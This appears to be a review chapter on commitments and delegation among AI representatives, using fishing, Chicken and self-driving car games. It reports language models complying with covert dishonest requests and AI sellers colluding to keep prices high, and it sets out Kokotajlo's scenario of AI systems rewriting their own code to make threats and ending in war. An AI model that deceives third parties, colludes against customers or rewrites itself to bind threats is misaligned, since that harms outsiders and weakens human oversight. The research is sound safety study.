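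The experiment shows the effect of delegation without commitment. Players could take back control on the next turn, and nobody knew when a delegate was acting, so any gain had to come from the quality of its offers. The results also suggest why people might resist delegation that commits them. One participant who chose the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." Participants hadn't learned that the model bargained better than people, which may have made them more cautious.

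Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the delegate acts unless its user vetoes the move within a short time. This could work well for trading chips, but in the lake example it would undo the commitment, because Alice could veto the modest catch after Bob had kept his side of the agreement.

### Two ways for a representative to fail

A representative can fail its principal by pursuing the wrong goal or by not working well with other representatives. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, call the first a *control* problem and the second a *cooperation* problem. In a *delegation game*, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Every outcome has two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for the principals.

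In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the Autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets 6 for taking the Autobahn or 2 for taking the beachfront road. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the Autobahn or by 2 on the beachfront road. Suppose the cars belong to Alice and Bob.

| | Bob's car: Autobahn | Bob's car: Beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's car: Autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
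| **Alice's car: Beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that Alice and Bob want exactly what their cars are built to pursue. Each car does better on the Autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and everyone gets 3. If the cars could commit to tossing a coin to decide which one takes the Autobahn, Alice and Bob would average 4 each. The cars are perfectly controlled, so Alice and Bob lose out only because the cars fail to cooperate.

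Now suppose Alice loves the sea. She values the beachfront at 6 and the Autobahn at 2, with the same penalties for congestion, but her car still has its original goals. Both cars take the Autobahn, so Alice gets -1 and Bob gets 3. If the cars learn to toss a coin, Alice and Bob average 4 each. But if Alice's car had her goals, it would take the beachfront every time, and both of them would get 6. Cooperation between the cars makes up for only part of the loss from Alice's lack of control over her car.

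#### Measuring control and cooperation

Sourbut and colleagues divide each problem into alignment (whether preferences agree) and capability (how well the agents pursue them). This gives four measures, each from 0 to 1.

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | How close an agent comes to its best available response to the others |
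| **Cooperation** | How closely the agents' preferences match one another | How far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best joint result |

To compare an agent's preferences with its principal's, the researchers first rescale both sets of payoffs to make them comparable, which leaves the preferences unchanged. They then measure the distance between the two:

alignment = 1 − (distance between the rescaled payoffs) / 2.

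A score of 1 means identical preferences and 0 means opposite ones. Under the distance measure used in the simulations, sea-loving Alice and her car score about 0.16.

The last measure, the agents' capability to cooperate, is where commitments matter. When each car does the best it can for itself, the only equilibrium gives an average payoff of 3, and the best joint result gives 4. Two cars that average 3.5 would therefore score 0.5. The measure doesn't depend on whether the agents cooperate through commitments, communication, norms or institutions.

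Each of the four measures can take any value while the others stay the same. The researchers prove that principals can lose an arbitrarily large amount even with perfect control. They also generated random games, held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth. On average, the principals did better as each measure rose.

#### Perfect scores can still leave someone behind

If every agent shares its principal's preferences and the agents cooperate perfectly, the result is Pareto efficient for the principals. According to *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, however, it may not give them the highest total payoff, because the agents may give the principals' interests different weights than the total does.

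The car example shows how this can hurt one side. In the case where both passengers prefer the Autobahn, doubling all the payoffs of Alice's car leaves its preferences unchanged, so it is still perfectly aligned with her. But two cars that maximise their combined payoff will now always give Alice's car the Autobahn, because that totals 12 + 2 = 14, while giving it to Bob's car totals 4 + 6 = 10. Alice herself gets 6 and Bob gets 2, which is less than the 3 he would have had if the cars had not cooperated.

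The model also leaves out the choice of agent, which is central to commitment. It takes each principal's agent as given and doesn't focus on how principals respond to one another's choices. On the lake, Alice's representative serves her by passing up the 3 she would be tempted to take. A test that checked only whether a representative was doing what its principal currently wanted would count this kept commitment as a failure of control.

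### When people delegate dishonesty

A representative can also serve its principal at someone else's expense. In experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025), which Han and colleagues review, people were more likely to behave dishonestly when they delegated to a machine. They preferred covert dishonesty, implied by the agent's design, to giving an explicit order. The effect extended to language models. Han and colleagues expect AI systems to comply with such requests because developers currently design them to please their users.

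Terrucha and colleagues cite evidence that people who delegate selfish decisions can shift the blame, and that they can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. This seems to conflict with the finding that people become fairer when they program an agent, but the tasks may explain the difference. In the collective-risk game, players had to specify exactly how much their agent would pay towards a target that would benefit the whole group. When people can give instructions that leave the dishonest part unsaid, they can profit without quite deciding to cheat.

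If so, the form of the instructions matters as much as the decision to delegate. A representative that Bob can inspect needs explicit rules, which would make it harder for Alice to hide behind a vague request. But Bob would check only the promises made to him. He would have no reason to object if the representative kept those promises and cheated a third person.

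## When do commitments leave someone worse off?

On the lake, Bob can't use a commitment to push Alice below her default outcome. She gets 0 by default, when both overfish, and she can secure 0 whatever he does. In Chicken, a commitment can leave the other driver worse off. If both drivers would have swerved by default, each would have gotten 3, but a driver who visibly can't swerve limits the other to 1. A commitment can therefore hurt the other side whenever that side's default outcome is better than the worst the committing party can impose. Commitments can also hurt the people who make them and outsiders who have no say in them.

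### Threats

A device that makes promises credible can usually make threats credible too. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that conditional commitments are powerful because they can support precise promises or threats.

A threat and a promise can work together, as in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until she pays. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware is more effective if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the files. Suppose Alice's files are worth $10,000 to her. If she thinks there is an even chance that the hacker will restore them, she will pay at most $5,000. If the hacker's software can prove that it will release them, she will pay up to $10,000. After an attack, the proof may help Alice, because she can be sure of getting her files back if she pays. But it also doubles what the hacker can charge, which makes attacks more profitable.

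Unequal access to commitment devices can also leave someone worse off. If only Alice can bind herself in Chicken, she gets 5 and Bob gets 1. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns of an arms race in commitments, because assistants that can commit more credibly are more likely to get their way, potentially at other people's expense.

A threat works only if its target believes it, so if Alice would have to inspect Bob's hardware to believe his threat, she can defend herself by refusing to look. She would gladly inspect it to verify a promise that benefits her. This gives promises an advantage when verification takes effort, but not when the threat is easy to see, such as when a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. Hammond and colleagues also favour norms and reputation over commitment devices. Someone who wants a reputation for carrying out threats has to accept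 the losses from carrying them out and avoid punishment afterwards.

Alice could also bind herself never to give in. To deter Bob, however, she has to do this before he commits to his threat.

### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions have a reason to commit as early as possible. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and give in to anyone who has already committed, however unfair the demand.

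Suppose Alice and Bob each choose whether to throw out their steering wheel or wait and respond, and neither sees the other's choice until both have chosen. Assume that if both wait, both swerve.

| | Bob waits | Bob commits to dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Alice commits to dare** | 5, 1 | -9, -9 |

This is the payoff table for Chicken, so the ability to commit has only moved the conflict to an earlier stage. Alice expects to gain by committing if she thinks the chance that Bob will commit is below one in six. If Bob thinks the same about her, both commit and each gets -9.

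Both sides would be safer if they took longer to learn about each other, but each risks losing the advantage by waiting. *The Commitment Races problem* adds that a commitment has the advantage if the other side learns of it before making its own, regardless of which commitment is made first. An AI system might learn of a commitment by predicting what the other side will do.

Even well-intentioned commitments can be dangerous. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. When they meet years later, each sees the other's idea of a fair demand as bullying, and they go to war.

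Kokotajlo argues that AI systems could make drastic commitments by altering their own code, could prove them more easily than people can, and might be harder to retaliate against. This is his reply to the objection that people can already make threats but rarely end up in costly fights. He isn't certain the problem is a big one. The argument is theoretical, and CT-Bench doesn't test it, because its code enforced only contracts that both players had agreed to.

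#### What conditional commitments can repair

If the drivers use suitable programs that read each other, both can swerve and get 3, and neither gains by committing first. This works only if each program reads the other before either driver's choice becomes final.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes how a delay in verification could lead two AI systems to make incompatible commitments. Each can bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and both may do so before either can verify what the other has done, even though no division can give both of them 60%.

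A compulsory waiting period would let them see the clash and withdraw. But each would still prefer the other to withdraw, so they would be playing Chicken again as the deadline approached. The rules would have to specify what happens if neither withdraws.

Conditional commitments don't help against someone who has already committed unconditionally. If Bob has thrown out his wheel, Alice can only swerve and get 1 or crash and get -9. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests that unconditional commitments by a single party may be the easiest to make, because an agent only needs some way to change its own options or incentives. AI systems may therefore be able to make the unconditional commitments that cause crashes before they can make conditional ones that prevent them.

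Conditional programs can also conflict when their principals misjudge each other, as *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* describes. Renegotiation and altered goals can limit the damage, but only if they are set up before the conflict.

A quicker solution has proved hard to find. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued that an AI system could escape the race by not simulating the other side until it had committed itself. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the method might stop a small overlap between two demands from leading to disaster.

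### Restraint that selfish people can exploit

Alice's own commitment can also hurt her. If her representative cooperates whatever Bob does, he can overfish and take 3. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) studies what happens when a whole population can choose representatives like hers.

In their model, people meet in random pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Some are selfish. The others are *conditional cooperators*, who get an extra benefit, b, when both sides cooperate. This benefit is personal satisfaction and adds nothing to their material payoff. Nobody can see which type a partner is, but everyone knows the share of each type.

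#### Cooperation without AI

Take the payoffs from the fishing game and let b = 2. A conditional cooperator values mutual cooperation at 4 and the other outcomes at their usual payoffs. If her partner cooperates with probability p, her two choices are worth:

- cooperate: 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1
- defect: 3p

Cooperating is at least as good if p is 1/2 or more. Selfish people always defect, so cooperation is possible only if at least half the population are conditional cooperators. In general, the threshold is

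(P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S),

where R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, T from defecting against a cooperator, P from mutual defection and S from cooperating with a defector. Here it is 1 / (2 + 2 − 3 + 0 + 1) = 1/2.

If only 40% of people are conditional cooperators, everyone overfishes and gets 0, including pairs who would both have liked to cooperate.

#### Adding a restrained AI

Now suppose everyone uses an AI representative. A *restrained* AI can only cooperate, while a *free* AI can choose whether to cooperate. Partners see which kind they are facing before they act.

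A conditional cooperator with a free AI will cooperate with a restrained AI because she knows it can't defect. Selfish people will defect against it. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, the first person to adopt a restrained AI can expect 4x − (1 − x) = 5x − 1, compared with 0 from a free one. Adopting it is therefore better for that person if x is above 1/5, so a restrained AI can make cooperation possible even when conditional cooperators are well short of half the population.

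Not all conditional cooperators adopt a restrained AI, because one with a free AI can still cooperate with restrained partners without exposing herself to selfish ones. When x is 40%, the two choices are equally attractive once a quarter of the whole population has a restrained AI. The table gives material payoffs, which leave out the extra satisfaction.

| | Share of the population | Average material payoff |
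|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators with a restrained AI | 25% | 0.20 |
| Conditional cooperators with a free AI | 15% | 0.50 |
| Selfish people with a free AI | 60% | 0.75 |

At first, everyone does better than the 0 they got before. But selfish people gain the most, because they can take 3 from every restrained partner they meet.

#### Why demand fades

Ao and Wu assume that the type with the higher material payoff gradually becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators falls, so people with a restrained AI meet fewer partners who cooperate and more who exploit them. Once x drops below a third, their average material payoff is negative, but they still find the restrained AI worthwhile because they get satisfaction from cooperating. As x approaches a fifth, the last of them stop using the restrained AI.

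The restrained AI helps people cooperate for a while, but everyone then overfishes and earns 0 again, and only 20% of people are conditional cooperators, down from 40%. Without the AI, both types would have earned 0 throughout and the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%.

Ao and Wu also consider what happens if people sometimes can't see which AI they are facing, or if the restraint sometimes fails. The table applies their formulas to the fishing game.

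| | Share of conditional cooperators at which demand disappears |
|---|---|
| The restraint is always visible and never fails | 20% |
| Partners recognise the AI only 80% of the time | 25% |
| The restraint fails 10% of the time | 18.75% |

When partners may not recognise a restrained AI, they cooperate with it less, so people stop using it sooner, and the share of conditional cooperators also stops falling sooner. If partners can see the restraint but it occasionally fails, they still cooperate because they know it usually holds, and its user sometimes gets the chance to defect. The restrained AI therefore stays attractive for longer, and the share of conditional cooperators falls further.

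The result could change if anyone could refuse a partner and get 0 instead. In one equilibrium, both types adopt the restrained AI and refuse to deal with anyone who hasn't. Selfish people then need the restrained AI to find partners, so everyone gets 2 and neither type gains on the other.

But the right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome. Whenever conditional cooperators make up more than 20% of the population, there are still equilibria in which selfish people do better. If walking away lowers a person's payoff by 0.5, such equilibria can exist when conditional cooperators make up as little as 10%.

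#### How much depends on the kind of restraint?

The erosion depends on the representative cooperating unconditionally. Suppose people could choose one that cooperates only with representatives that are sure to cooperate in return. A selfish person with a free AI would get nothing from such a representative, and would do better to adopt one too and get 2. Once everyone used it, both types would earn the same. Ao and Wu's model doesn't offer this choice, so it is better evidence against unconditional restraint than against commitment in general.

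The model also assumes that people's preferences follow material success, without data on whether or how fast this would happen. The short-term exploitation doesn't depend on this assumption.

### Promises that can't bend

A promise that looked sensible when Alice made it may be harmful by the time she has to keep it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract leaves out exceptions that both sides intend, such as no delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop and no payment for rotten peas. People also leave gaps on purpose, because extra terms can cost too much to write or enforce, or because they expect to know more later.

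Courts and customs fill many of these gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she will walk round it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase. A device that enforces only the written terms of an agreement has the same weakness.

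Adding more terms to an agreement doesn't always help. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect skills that tests don't measure, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, if Alice and Bob limit only the weight of fish they land, each boat might keep to the agreement but still harm the lake by throwing back dead fish to make room for more valuable ones.

#### Mistakes that nobody can stop

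Errors are especially dangerous when a commitment includes a punishment. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders could no longer order it. Hammond and colleagues use Perimeter as an example of how a commitment can deter an enemy but leave little chance of preventing disaster after a false alarm. They add that when many agents' commitments depend on one another, a few triggers could spread damage through a whole network.

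A person who has the power to intervene may not use it. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. Principals may also have a reason to remove human control, since some threats are credible only if nobody can call them off.

#### Leaving without cheating

An exit clause could let Alice break a promise when keeping it would do serious harm. But if she alone decides when the clause applies, she can always claim an emergency and take 3 instead of 2. Bob would expect this and overfish too.

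An independent judge could decide instead, even an imperfect one. If Bob cooperates and the judge lets Alice overfish with probability w, Bob averages 2 − 3w. This is more than the 0 he would get by overfishing, as long as w is below 2/3.

An exit fee would work without a judge. Suppose Alice can overfish if she pays Bob 3, the amount he loses when she does. In normal times she gains only 1 by overfishing, so she keeps her promise. If a food shortage makes the large catch worth 7 to her, she pays the fee and keeps 4, which is more than the 2 she would get by keeping her promise. Bob gets -1 from fishing and 3 from the fee, for the same total of 2 as before. This works only if Alice has the money and money can make up for Bob's loss.

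Without an exit clause, she would have to ask Bob to change the agreement. She gains 5 by overfishing during the shortage, so he could demand almost all of that gain in return. Economists call this *hold-up*. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the original contract sets the terms for any later bargaining, so before signing, the parties need to consider how they might later change the agreement.

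Exit fees could also make a device better suited to promises than to threats. In Chicken, a promise to swerve holds if the exit fee is more than 2, because daring against a driver who swerves yields 5 instead of 3. A threat to crash holds only if the fee is more than 10, because swerving at the last moment yields 1 instead of -9. A device with exit fees capped at 5 would therefore support the promise but not the threat.

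A limit like this wouldn't stop threats that do little harm to the person carrying them out. If Bob threatens to overfish unless Alice accepts a smaller share, he doesn't need a device to make him follow through, because overfishing is already his best choice. For the most dangerous threats, Hammond and colleagues suggest restricting where AI systems may make commitments, as in existing efforts to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command.

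### Gains at other people's expense

A commitment can benefit every principal and still make the world worse. Suppose Alice and Bob sell their fish in a village where the price of a crate is $12 minus $1 for every crate the two of them bring to market. Fishing costs them nothing, and the lake has plenty of fish.

| | They compete | They commit to a smaller catch |
|---|---|---|
| Crates from each boat | 4 | 3 |
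| Price of a crate | $4 | $6 |
| Each seller's profit | $16 | $18 |
| Customers' total gain | $32 | $18 |

The last row is the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay for the fish and what they actually pay. The sellers together gain $4, and the customers lose $14.

Without a commitment, the smaller catch wouldn't last, because if Bob brings 3 crates, Alice can earn $20.25 by bringing 4.5. Customers benefit from the sellers' inability to trust each other, which a conditional commitment would remove.

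#### What do AI sellers do?

Yao and colleagues also had language models play a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce, as Alice and Bob do here. As in their bidding experiment, the models tended to pursue the highest combined payoff when their instructions covered several rounds and explained that the game wasn't zero-sum. In a real market, firms doing this could produce less and charge more.

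In larger groups, agents came close to the best joint result when they could observe each agent's actions, but not when they saw only the total. Transparency can therefore help sellers collude as well as help principals cooperate.

Yao and colleagues cite some studies in which AI agents kept prices above the competitive level and others in which the agents behaved so inconsistently that their behaviour looked almost random. They acknowledge that their own results depend on the model and its instructions.

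Experiments on cooperation can also hide this harm. In CoopEval's price-cutting game, "cooperation" means keeping the price high. The scores count only the players' payoffs and leave out the buyers who would pay that price.

#### What competition law can reach

Competition law in the United States and the European Union generally forbids rival sellers from agreeing to fix prices or restrict output. Using software to carry out the agreement doesn't make it legal. If Alice and Bob knowingly choose representatives that each restrict catches only if the other does, a court could treat this as an agreement even if they never signed a contract.

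The law has more trouble with sellers who keep prices high without agreeing to. A seller can usually legally watch a rival's prices and respond independently. If two AI agents separately learn that price cuts lead to retaliation, customers may pay as much as they would under a cartel, but a regulator may find no agreement to prosecute.

Explicit commitments should be easier to detect, because Alice has to show Bob something that convinces him. A regulator who obtained the same code or signed record could use it as evidence. But protected hardware could delete part of this evidence, and a zero-knowledge proof could convince Bob without leaving a readable copy of the rule. So regulators might need access to a commitment device's rules before sellers start using it.

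They would also have to distinguish harmful restrictions from useful ones. If the lake were running out of fish, the same agreement to catch less could protect future customers as well as the sellers. Neither representative can tell whether a restriction is harmful by checking that the other will keep its promise, so someone has to consider the interests of people outside the agreement.
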